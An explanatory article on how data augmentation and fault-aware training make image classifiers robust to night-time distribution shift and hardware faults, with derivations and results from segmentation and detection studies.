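# Data augmentation for neural network robustness to unseen conditions and hardware faults

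## What are distribution shift, hardware faults and data augmentation?

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples to a neural network's training data. For example, an engineer darkens, rotates or crops a photograph and keeps its correct label, so that the trained network handles pictures unlike the originals better. Fault-aware training, a related method, alters numbers inside the network during training to keep its outputs correct when the chip running it malfunctions. Both methods are often tested on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

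### How an image classifier computes and learns

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before it and passes on the results. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights. In a convolutional layer, the weights form small grids called kernels. A three-by-three kernel slides across the image, and at every position the layer multiplies the nine weights by the nine numbers beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid called a feature map, and each kernel produces its own. For example, if a kernel responds to vertical edges, its feature map has large values wherever the image has a vertical edge. Later layers apply the same operation to the feature maps, and the last layer turns the result into a score for each possible label.

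Two further operations usually follow each convolution. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the first of them to speed up training. It brings the values in a feature map to a common scale:

$$\text{BatchNorm}(x) = \gamma \cdot \frac{x - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $x$ is one value in the feature map, $\mathrm{E}[x]$ and $\mathrm{Var}[x]$ are the mean and variance of such values, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which rescale and shift the result, along with its weights. With a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, a value of 6 becomes 2 before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied. During training, the layer computes the mean and variance over the current batch, a small group of images processed together. In use, it applies fixed values stored from training,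 so the output for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch. One enormous value in a training batch shifts the mean, inflates the variance and changes the normalised form of every other value in that feature map, which matters when engineers insert faults on purpose.

The other operation is the activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. It replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. It has no upper limit, so an erroneously large positive value passes to the next layer.

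Training sets the weights with the help of a loss function $\ell$, a measure of how far the network's output for an image lies from the correct label. For a training set of $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the aim is to find weights $w$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's output. The computer passes a batch through the network and works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss. This calculation runs from the last layer back to the first, hence its name, backpropagation. The computer then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the procedure over the whole training set many times.

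The average covers only the training images, so a low $L(w)$ is evidence of good performance only on images that resemble them, processed by hardware that computes correctly. New images may not resemble the training set, and hardware can make errors.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a network's training data and the data it meets in use. The usual analysis starts from the probability that an input $X$ and a label $Y$ occur together, and splits it into two factors, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) does for software that models what students know:

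$$P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\, P(X)$$

$P(X)$ is how often each kind of input occurs, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of each label for a given input. Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ alone, where new kinds of input arrive but the labels depend on the inputs as before. Concept shift, also called concept drift, is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ alone, where the same inputs arrive but their correct labels have changed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example of each. Covariate shift occurs when the training data come from one social media platform and the test data from another. Concept shift occurs when articles are sorted into local and world news and the newspaper's location changes, because this changes which articles count as local.

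Nightfall is mainly a covariate shift. The images get darker and headlights appear, but a photograph of a bus should still be labelled "bus". Real streets may also bring some label shift, a change in how common each label is, since fewer pedestrians are out at night. Existing labels are still correct under covariate shift, so engineers can reuse them on inputs that look different. Extra training on old data is more limited under concept shift, because the labels themselves are out of date and altering the images doesn't correct them.

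The division between covariate shift and concept shift is not always clear. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is ill-defined where the old and new inputs do not cover the same cases. For example, a training set of only day scenes does not show how labels depend on night scenes, so there is nothing to compare the night-time labels with. People know that a bus is still a "bus" after dark, but they cannot confirm this from the training data.

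### Data augmentation as a formula

Augmentation puts that outside knowledge to work. The idea is fairly old: Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trace it back at least to 1992, when Henry Baird built a program that computed degraded versions of a given image. (In Bayesian statistics the same term has an unrelated meaning, the introduction of auxiliary variables to ease a calculation.)

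Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, express augmentation as a change to the loss. Let $g$ be an alteration, such as a rotation by some angle, which the computer draws at random from a distribution $Q$ of alterations. The loss on each example then gives way to its average over all the alterations:

$$L_{\text{aug}}(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{g \sim Q}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(g\,x_i),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

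Here $\mathbb{E}_{g \sim Q}$ is the average over random draws of $g$ from $Q$. The alteration $g$ acts on the image $x_i$ but not the label $y_i$. If $Q$ contained only the alteration that changes nothing, the formula would reduce to the ordinary average loss.

Some alterations, such as rotations, have infinitely many versions, so the computer cannot apply them all. It can instead draw a finite number $n$ of them, apply each to every training image and average over the $N \times n$ results. More often, it draws a new alteration for each image every time the image comes up in training. Chen, Dobriban and Lee show that this second method minimises $L_{\text{aug}}$ without ever computing it, because the weight change at each step is noisier than the exact calculation would give but points the same way on average.

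People choose $Q$ to suit the task, because an alteration that works for photographs of cats may ruin a set of digits. Bouyahia and colleagues warn that some alterations change the label, as when a handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. If the altered copy keeps its old label, the network trains on a mislabelled example. A large sideways shift can also do harm by pushing the object out of the frame.

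Chen and colleagues also distinguish alterations that reflect a symmetry from those that add noise. If rotated cats are as common as upright ones in a collection, rotating the images leaves the distribution unchanged, whereas adding noise always changes it. Their theory covers symmetries, and they regard training with noise as a fundamentally different technique that is also called data augmentation. The formula for $L_{\text{aug}}$ fits both, but a theorem about symmetries gives no guarantee about noise.

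### Hardware faults

A network with a low training loss can also fail because the chip running it makes arithmetic errors. A hardware fault is an unintended change in a circuit or memory cell. *Resilience of deep learning applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and Miele, 2024), a review of 85 articles, lists radiation, ageing and voltage overscaling (running a chip below its normal voltage, usually to save power) among the causes.

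Hardware faults can be permanent or transient. The textbook permanent fault is the stuck-at fault, in which a cell or wire always holds the same value, 0 or 1, whatever the circuit tries to write there. The textbook transient fault is the single event upset, in which a particle strikes the chip and causes a bit flip, changing one binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The cell is undamaged and works normally at the next write, but if the flipped bit belongs to a stored weight, the weight stays wrong until something overwrites it.

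Transient faults are rare on any one device. In *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022) put the rate for a modern graphics processor, the kind of chip that commonly runs neural networks, at about one error every three to four years under natural neutron radiation. They are concerned about the total across many devices. At that rate, ten million processors running around the clock would together have roughly 7,000 to 9,000 errors a day.

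In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish a fault, which is the cause, from an error, which is a wrong value somewhere in the system, and a failure, which occurs when the system delivers wrong service to its user. They note that many errors never reach the user. In *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) sort the outcomes of faults into three kinds. A masked fault has no effect on the software. A crash or reboot is disruptive but obvious. Silent data corruption is more troublesome because the output is wrong but raises no alarm.

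A fault can change a classifier's scores without changing its decision. For example, it might lower the score for "bird" from 0.91 to 0.84 while "bird" remains the top label. Engineers call silent data corruption tolerable if the decision stays the same and critical if it changes, for example from "bird" to "dog".

A second way to measure the damage is to compare accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test images that the network classifies correctly with no faults present. Regret is accuracy without faults minus accuracy with faults, in percentage points, so a network that falls from 90% to 75% has a regret of 15.

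To measure the effects of faults or train networks to withstand them, researchers deliberately introduce faults in simulation or on a device. This is called fault injection, and it requires a fault model, a description of how faults appear in software: where they occur, how many values they change and how large the errors are. Bolchini and colleagues use "fault model" only for circuit-level descriptions and call higher-level ones "error models". Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues use "fault model" for the software-level description, which is the one that matters for training.

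Bolchini and colleagues point out that researchers who study hardware faults assume the input is genuine. Image corruptions are degradations of the input such as noise, blur, fog or low contrast, and researchers who study them ordinarily assume that the hardware works.

### From night scenes to faults

Cavagnero and colleagues connected the two subjects in 2022. They start with a classifier that is trained only on day scenes and performs worse at night. The common remedy is augmentation aimed at that gap, and they mention greyscaling, which removes colour, and solarisation, which inverts bright pixels. They see a network trained without hardware faults as being in much the same position, so they propose "the very same strategy" for transient faults. During training, a program randomly alters the feature maps as a fault would but leaves the label unchanged. Minimising the loss as usual then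 favours weights that give the right answer despite the alterations. They cite an earlier attempt to inject faults during training, on quantised networks, which store their numbers with few bits. They tested their proposal on a standard image classifier.

The parallel is close enough to write down. Split the network into an early part $F_1$, which turns the image into feature maps, and a late part $F_2$, which turns the feature maps into an answer. Let $\varphi$ be a fault drawn at random from a fault model $\Phi$, which may also include the case of no fault. Fault-aware training then minimises

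$$L_{\text{fault}}(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\varphi \sim \Phi}\Big[\ell\big(F_2(\varphi(F_1(x_i))),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

Image augmentation randomly alters the picture before the first layer, whereas in this formula the alteration applies to the values partway through the network. Other versions of fault-aware training alter the stored weights, replacing $w$ with $\varphi(w)$. None of these methods changes the label $y_i$.

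Ioffe and Szegedy observed that covariate shift can affect part of a network as well as the whole, because the later layers take the output of the early layers as their input. They meant the drift that training causes in those values, and later researchers have disputed whether this drift explains the success of batch normalisation. But the observation also fits hardware faults, which helps explain why the transfer from images to faults is plausible. A feature map with a block of extremely large values is outside the training distribution of the later layers, $F_2$, just as a night scene is outside that of the whole network.

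The analogy has limits. With images, someone has to judge whether an alteration preserves the label, and that judgement can be wrong, as with the 6 and the 9. A hardware fault leaves the image unchanged, so the label stays correct however severe the fault, but the fault may destroy information that later layers need to predict the label. Night also lasts for hours and affects every image, whereas a fault may affect one calculation in several years. A network protected against faults therefore runs without them nearly all the time, and any loss of clean accuracy affects every image it processes. An injected fault is also more like noise than like a rotation under the division that Chen and colleagues draw.

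In their 2025 paper, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2022 paper, keep the general point about unfamiliar conditions but drop the example of day and night. Instead, they compare fault-aware training with adversarial training, where the training set includes images deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Neither version of the argument specifies $\Phi$, but the choice of $\Phi$ matters as much as the choice of $Q$ does for images. Cavagnero and colleagues argue that a realistic fault model is essential because a network trained only against single bit flips in its feature maps would be prepared for much milder faults than real hardware produces.

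## Why does a network trained on day scenes fail at night?

A network trained on day scenes fails at night because darkness makes familiar objects look unfamiliar and keeps some information out of the image. Training can address the first problem but cannot restore the missing information. Most experiments measure both effects together as a single drop in score, but a few comparisons measure them separately.

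### What darkness does to an image

A camera sensor counts photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $N/\sqrt{N} = \sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 photons the noise is about 1% of the signal, and with 100 photons it is 10%. The sensor's electronics also add noise, which matters more when the signal is weak. Amplifying a dark picture amplifies its noise too.

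Contrast also falls. An ordinary digital photograph stores each colour in 256 levels. Suppose that by day a coat is 40 levels brighter than the wall behind it. If the light falls to a hundredth of its daytime level and the camera does not compensate, the difference shrinks to 0.4 of a level, and rounding may erase it.

A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs anything that moves. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) filmed *ACDC*, a collection of Swiss driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night, at 30 frames a second, which limits each exposure to a thirtieth of a second. A car at 50 km/h covers about 46 cm in that time.

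Night also changes the light itself. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, start from a standard model of reflection. For a surface without gloss, it comes down to roughly

$$E_c(\mathbf{x}) = e_c(\mathbf{x})\, R_c(\mathbf{x})$$

where $E_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the light of colour $c$ that reaches the camera from point $\mathbf{x}$, $e_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the light falling on that point, and $R_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the share that the material reflects. Only $R_c$ belongs to the object. By day, $e_c$ is fairly even outside the shadows. At night it differs from lamp to lamp in strength and colour, so the same grey wall may look orange under a street lamp, white in the headlights and black in between. The lamps also cause glare, and wet roads and windows mirror them.

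Fog changes an image more evenly than night does. In *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020) consider night the harder problem and give the patterns of artificial light as an example. According to *LiDSeg* (2026), fog, rain and snow mostly scatter and weaken light in much the same way across an image's channels, so one simple correction helps a lot.

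### How the failure passes through the network

A network learns whatever features predict the label in its training images. In daytime images the sky is a bright, smooth region at the top, so brightness is a useful cue for "sky", but that cue is gone after dark. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) give examples in *See Clearer at Night* from semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image as road, car, sky and so on. At night their network missed the sky in two example scenes and a whole petrol station in one of them. On a dark campus road, filmed without headlights, it labelled the bushes and motorcycles beside the road as road.

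Batch normalisation can make matters worse, because after training on day scenes its stored mean and standard deviation describe daylight. Here is an example with invented numbers. One channel (a single feature map) has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 over the training images. At night its mean is 3 and its standard deviation 1.5. A fall of this size is plausible, since a convolution is a weighted sum: dimming the image to 30% of its brightness would, constant terms aside, bring the mean to 3 and the standard deviation to 1.2, and noise could supply the remaining spread. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the normalised mean is

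$$\frac{10 - 10}{4} = 0 \ \text{ by day}, \qquad \frac{3 - 10}{4} = -1.75 \ \text{ at night},$$

and the normalised standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.375. If the values follow a bell curve, about half of them are positive by day and get through the next ReLU. At night a value has to exceed 10 to get through, which puts it 4.7 standard deviations above the night-time mean, and only one or two in a million do. Later layers then receive zeros where they used to receive a pattern. Other channels can err in the opposite direction. For instance, a kernel that responds to dark patches may produce far larger values than it ever did in training.

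Lengyel and colleagues observed such a shift in a real network. They rendered computer models of objects from ten classes, trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on pictures under normal lighting, and tested it on pictures that differed only in the strength or colour of the light. Accuracy fell quickly as the light moved away from the training conditions, and the average feature-map values shifted in every layer they examined, from early to late.

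An obvious fix is to recompute the means and standard deviations on night images, a method called AdaBN. In the invented example, this brings the normalised mean back to 0. But AdaBN comes nowhere near restoring daytime performance, so outdated statistics are not the whole problem. Lengyel and colleagues found that it raised a day-trained segmentation network's score from 30.6 to 31.3 out of 100 on one set of night-time street scenes and from 34.1 to 36.3 on another. They report a clear gain for image classification, but *Similarity Min-Max* (2023) reports a gain of only one percentage point on the same images, from 53.3% to 54.3%. Rescaling a channel cannot bring back a cue that the image no longer contains, and dividing by 1.5 instead of 4 also magnifies the noise. A single adjustment to the whole picture cannot correct light that varies from lamp to lamp, and normalising the brightness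 of the input pictures did not help Lengyel and colleagues' classifier either.

### A bound on the error at night

Learning theory offers a general statement about such failures. In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues consider a source distribution $S$, here day scenes, and a target distribution $T$, here night scenes. For any classifier $h$ from a family $H$, for example all the settings of one network's weights, they prove that

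$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S, T) + \lambda$$

The error of a classifier $h$ at night, $\epsilon_T(h)$, is at most its error by day, plus a distance between the day and night distributions, plus $\lambda$. The distance is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees by day and how often it disagrees at night. $\lambda$ is the combined day and night error of $h^*$, the classifier in the family that minimizes that sum.

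The proof takes three steps:

1. If $h$ is wrong about a night scene, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So the night error of $h$ is at most the night error of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement at night.
2. By the definition of the distance, their rate of disagreement at night is at most their rate by day plus $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}$.
3. They can disagree about a day scene only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement by day is at most the sum of their day errors.

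Adding these up gives the bound.

The last two terms correspond loosely to the two ways darkness causes errors. The distance grows when night scenes look different from day scenes. $\lambda$ grows when night images lack the information needed to label them, because then every classifier, including $h^*$, makes many errors at night.

However, the bound gives only a maximum for the night error. If the day error were 5%, half the distance 30% and $\lambda$ 10%, the night error could be anything up to 45%. For a large network, the bound may be useless. Day and night photographs are easy to tell apart, so a flexible family of classifiers probably contains two that agree on nearly every day scene and disagree on nearly every night scene. Half the distance is then close to 100%, and any error rate satisfies the inequality. Calculating $\lambda$ also requires labelled night images, which engineers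 usually lack. They therefore have to measure the gap between day and night error experimentally.

### How large the gap is

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, such as "car", it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of car pixels that the network labels as car, $FP$ the number of other pixels that it labels as car, and $FN$ the number of car pixels that it misses. If 100 pixels show a car and the network labels 100 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80/(80 + 20 + 20), or 67%. The mean over all classes is the mIoU.

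Sakaridis and colleagues took networks trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of daytime street scenes, and tested them on the 500 night images in ACDC's test set. They also trained the same designs on ACDC's 400 night training images.

| Network | Night mIoU after training on Cityscapes (day) | Night mIoU after training on ACDC night images |
|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 29.0 | 52.2 |
| DeepLabv2 | 30.1 | 45.4 |
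| DeepLabv3+ | 25.0 | 59.2 |
| HRNet | 20.6 | 63.2 |

HRNet scores 80.4 on Cityscapes, so it loses about 60 points between German day scenes and Swiss night scenes. It is the worst of the four networks after day training and the best after night training. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that powerful networks fit Cityscapes too closely. In support, they trained HRNet on Cityscapes and ACDC together, and it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, roughly matching or beating networks trained on each dataset separately.

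Scores are similar on the older Dark Zurich collection, where Sakaridis and colleagues report 28.5 for RefineNet and 28.8 for DeepLabv2 after training on Cityscapes. Both networks also scored between 22 and 33 on two other small sets of night scenes.

Darkness accounts for only part of these losses, because Cityscapes also differs from the night sets in its streets and cameras. In another ACDC experiment, DeepLabv3+ scored 46.0 at night after training on ACDC's rainy scenes, which contain no night images, compared with 25.0 after training on Cityscapes. Training on rainy scenes from the same camera and country thus gained 21 points, compared with 34 from training on night images. Some of that gain may come from dull light and wet reflections, which rain and night have in common, but the shared camera and similar streets probably help too.

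Object detection allows a cleaner comparison. A detector draws boxes around objects and names them. It is usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when the detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues, 2026) divided BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, into day and night, with the same number of training images for each, about 25,000. It trained eight versions of the YOLO detector on each set, some starting from weights trained on other photographs ("pre-trained") and others from scratch.

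| Detector | Day-trained, tested by day | Day-trained, tested at night | Night-trained, tested at night | Night-trained, tested by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-tiny, from scratch | 46.5 | 34.9 | 43.2 | 32.6 |
| YOLOv7, pre-trained | 60.1 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 49.2 |
| YOLOv7x, pre-trained | 60.5 | 50.4 | 54.8 | 51.3 |
| YOLOv7x, from scratch | 59.5 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| YOLOv9-S, pre-trained | 51.2 | 40.0 | 46.3 | 38.8 |
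| YOLOv9c, pre-trained | 57.0 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 47.2 |
| YOLOv9c, from scratch | 56.0 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 45.0 |
| YOLOv9-E, pre-trained | 59.5 | 51.2 | 53.4 | 50.3 |

The day-trained detectors lose between 7 and 12 points at night, far less than the segmentation networks do, partly because their day and night images come from the same collection. Scoring may also contribute. Segmentation is scored on the unlit background as well as the objects, and the ACDC annotators used daytime photographs to label areas that were too dark to read. An object that nobody could see in a BDD100K night image presumably has no box, so a detector isn't penalized for missing it.

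Pre-training narrowed the gap for YOLOv9c from 10.3 points to 7.3 but made almost no difference for YOLOv7x. Evidence on larger pre-trained models is thinner. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) used DINO, a large vision model pre-trained on unlabelled images, to help adapt a detector from clear days to clear nights. The detector scored 9.2 points higher than one adapted with an earlier method, which is encouraging but does not show how far it still falls short of daytime performance. Night is still among the hardest conditions in other recent work. In *GIFT* (2026), a detector trained on clear days scored 58.3 in daytime fog and 49.9 on rainy nights, though the rainy images are partly artificial. In *LiDSeg*, networks trained on all four ACDC conditions scored lowest at night, at 54.9 to 56.0 mIoU.

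### Unfamiliar appearance or missing information?

Comparing networks trained on night images with those trained on day images helps separate the two causes. Both are given the same dark pictures, so any gain from night training must come from information in the pictures. In Pavlitska and colleagues' experiment, night training recovers 2 to 8 points, depending on the detector. The night-trained detectors still score 3 to 6 points lower at night than the day-trained ones do by day.

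Missing information explains at most part of that remainder. Pavlitska and colleagues also trained each detector on both sets together, and its night score then came within 0.6 to 3.7 points of its day score. However, these detectors had twice as many training images, and many of the extra images were daytime views of the same kinds of objects that appear at night. The remaining gap is also hard to interpret because the day and night test images show different scenes.

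The last column of the table is the best evidence that unfamiliarity alone lowers detection scores. The night-trained detectors score 9 to 14 points below the day-trained ones when tested on day scenes. Almost everything visible at night is also visible by day, so missing information cannot explain this loss.

Lengyel and colleagues provide further evidence from image classification. They collected day and night photographs of ten common kinds of object and trained ResNet-18 on the day photographs. It classified 80.4% of the day test images correctly but only 48.3% of the night ones. They then added a layer in front of the network that divides the change in brightness between neighbouring points by the brightness itself, so halving the light halves both numbers and leaves the result unchanged. The layer adds no information to the picture and discards most of its colour, yet night accuracy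 rose to 59.7% and day accuracy rose slightly to 81.5%. The night photographs therefore already held the information behind that 11-point gain, but the original network did not use it. The rest of the gap is harder to explain, since the photographs came from three existing collections and may differ in more than their light.

Night images lack some of the information needed to identify a scene, and the Dark Zurich annotators measured how much. They first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in each night image, then used a daytime photograph taken from nearly the same position to label more of the scene. About a quarter of the labelled pixels (90.2 million of 366.8 million) were in areas they could not identify from the night image alone. When a second person annotated 20 of the images, the two annotators agreed on whether an area was readable for 95% of the pixels.

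A network need not fail on a quarter of each scene, since it may pick up differences too faint for the eye or guess from the surroundings that the black area above the roofs is sky. People can guess wrongly, too. BDD100K's annotators labelled every pixel in 345 of its night images without daytime photographs to consult, and Sakaridis and colleagues found severe errors in about 70% of those images, often sky labelled as building.

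ACDC has similar annotations, and Sakaridis and colleagues used them to estimate how much the unreadable areas lower a network's score. When they gave the night-trained DeepLabv3+ full credit for every pixel that the annotators could not read from the original image, its score rose from 59.2 to 67.1. The same credit raised the scores of networks trained and tested in rain from 73.5 to 75.0, and in snow from 70.5 to 72.0. Unreadable areas therefore account for about 8 points at night and 1.5 in rain or snow. Training on night images instead of Cityscapes had raised this network's score by 34 points, so most of its original failure was due to training on the wrong kind of images.

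The scores for individual classes fit this account. The night-trained network scores 94.7 on road, which headlights illuminate, higher than the networks for fog, rain and snow score in their own conditions. It does much worse than they do on surfaces that often stay dark, scoring 84.2 on sky, where the others score about 98, and 76.1 on vegetation, where they score 88 to 94. It also scores only 8.3 on trucks, compared with 67.7 for the network trained and tested in rain, and this difference alone lowers its 19-class average by about 3 points. The low truck score has little to do with visibility in general, and perhaps arises because the night images contain few trucks to learn from.

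### Converting night into day and day into night

If unfamiliar appearance is the main problem, engineers could make the night images look like day or make the training images look like night. Sun and colleagues tried both with CycleGAN, a pair of image-converting networks that learns from unmatched day and night photographs. One network, $G$, turns day into night, and the other, $F$, turns night into day. Training pushes each network to produce convincing images and requires that converting an image there and back return roughly the original, $F(G(x)) \approx x$. This discourages the networks from replacing the scene with a different one. Sun and colleagues trained the pair on 6,000 day and 6,000 night images from BDD100K.

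Their segmentation network scored 52.1 mIoU on day images and 32.7 on night images. When they converted the night images to day before feeding them in, the score fell to 29.9. When they converted 2,000 of the 7,000 training images to night, kept the labels and retrained the network, it scored 43.1 on the original night images and 53.0 on the day images. Retraining recovered about 10 of the 19 points lost at night, without any additional labelled night photographs. The test images were the same as before, so the network had lost those 10 points because it was unfamiliar with how night scenes look.

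The failure of the opposite conversion is harder to interpret. Missing information may be part of the reason, since a converter cannot recover a pedestrian that the camera did not record. But the converter also damages what the camera did record. It works on images of only 480 by 270 pixels, its textures differ from real ones, and Sun and colleagues warn that it may turn distant buildings into trees. They found that such flaws can do harm by themselves. When they converted all 7,000 training images to night, the score dropped below 30, even though the images now looked dark. Real textures from the unconverted images evidently matter as much as night-time lighting.

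These figures are rough because the night test set had only 32 images, from the same collection in which Sakaridis and colleagues found many labelling errors. The original training set also probably included a few night scenes, so the 32.7 is not purely a day-to-night result. Sun and colleagues found both effects again on 50 night images from Switzerland. The score fell from 36.7 to 32.7 when they converted the test images and rose to 45.1 when they converted training images.

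Later work on detection confirms that the converter's quality matters. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) compares several converters on BDD100K by adding their artificial night images to real day images for training. Some of the resulting detectors did worse than one trained on day images alone. Converters sometimes add objects that weren't in the scene, such as lights, so the detector trains on images that no longer match their labels.

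## What does augmentation change in what a network learns?

When Sun and colleagues retrained a segmentation network on artificial night scenes, it gained about 10 points at night, although the labels and streets were the same as before. Many settings of a network's weights usually fit the training images about equally well, so the ordinary loss differs little between them. Augmentation changes which of these settings has the lowest loss. A model with two weights can show how.

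### Noise as a penalty on the weights

A linear model multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products. Let the loss be the squared difference between this sum and a target $t$. Now suppose that training adds random noise $\xi_i$ to each input, independently, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The error becomes the old error plus $\sum_i w_i \xi_i$. Squaring it and averaging over the noise removes every cross term, because the noise averages to zero, and leaves

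$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i w_i (x_i + \xi_i) - t\big)^2\Big] = \big(\textstyle\sum_i w_i x_i - t\big)^2 + s^2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

Noise in the weights works similarly. If training multiplies each weight by $1 + \delta_i$, where the $\delta_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $s^2$, each product changes by $w_i x_i \delta_i$ and the same steps give

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i w_i (1 + \delta_i) x_i - t\big)^2\Big] = \big(\textstyle\sum_i w_i x_i - t\big)^2 + s^2 \sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

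For inputs (1, 1) and a target of 2, the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both give exactly 2, so their ordinary loss is the same. With either kind of noise, the penalty is $4s^2$ for (2, 0) and $2s^2$ for (1, 1), so training with noise favours spreading the weight over both inputs. The weights (1, 1) have the smallest penalty of any exact fit, since every exact fit has the form $(1 + a, 1 - a)$ and a penalty of $(2 + 2a^2)s^2$.

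If a hardware fault then holds the first weight at zero, the output is 0 with the weights (2, 0) and 1 with the weights (1, 1). When the fault is equally likely to hit either weight, the average squared error is 2 for (2, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). Whether spreading the weight across inputs helps a classifier depends on its margin. If the decision is correct whenever the output exceeds 0.5, (1, 1) still gives the correct decision after a fault in either weight, while (2, 0) does so only if the fault is in the second. With a threshold of 1.5, (1, 1) fails in both cases and (2, 0) in only one. Spreading the weight replaces a few large errors with many smaller ones, and the margin must be larger than those smaller errors. More inputs make each error smaller. With ten inputs of 1 and ten weights of 0.2, losing one weight only lowers the output from 2 to 1.8.

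This protection makes the output less accurate when nothing is disturbed. The weights that minimize the sum of the squared error and the penalty are each $2/(2 + s^2)$ rather than 1. With $s^2 = 0.25$, each weight is 0.89, and the undisturbed output is 1.78 instead of 2.

The two penalties agree in this example only because both inputs are 1. With inputs (2, 1) and the same target, the exact fit with the smallest input-noise penalty is (0.8, 0.4), which gets 1.6 of its output from the first input. The exact fit with the smallest weight-noise penalty is (0.5, 1), which gets 1 from each input. Losing the first weight therefore lowers the output by 1.6 in the first model but only by 1 in the second. So even in a linear model, training with input noise isn't the best preparation for a faulty weight.

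### The same penalties in a neural network

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extends the input-noise result to networks that are not linear. He expands the network's output $y$ around the undisturbed input as a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point by its slopes and curvatures there. Averaging the squared error over small noise then adds two terms to the loss. One contains the squared slopes. The other contains the curvatures multiplied by the error $y - t$, and Bishop shows that it vanishes, to this order of approximation, at the minimum of the total loss. There the output is already close to the average target for each input, so the errors cancel. What remains is the penalty

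$$s^2 \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

averaged over the training inputs. The slope $\partial y / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes with input $i$. In a linear model it is $w_i$, which gives back the first formula. Small input noise thus favours networks whose output changes slowly around the training images.

Bishop finds a similar penalty for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For a yes-or-no classifier that turns a raw score $a$ into a probability $y$ with the standard logistic function, the penalty is $y(1-y)(\partial a/\partial x_i)^2$. The factor $y(1-y)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99, so the penalty on an equally steep score is about 25 times greater when the network's prediction is uncertain.

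Murray and Edwards carried out the corresponding expansion for weight noise in the early 1990s, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*. Their main penalty is $s^2 \sum_i w_i^2 (\partial y/\partial w_i)^2$, which reduces to the second formula in a linear model. They point out that an input usually feeds several units, so noise on that input reaches them all, whereas each weight has its own noise. Duplicating a calculation therefore protects against faults in the copies but not against a bad image. For example, suppose two units each copy an input of 1 and the output is their average. Input noise of variance $s^2$ reaches the output unchanged, but independent noise of the same variance in the two weights partly cancels, leaving a variance of $s^2/2$.

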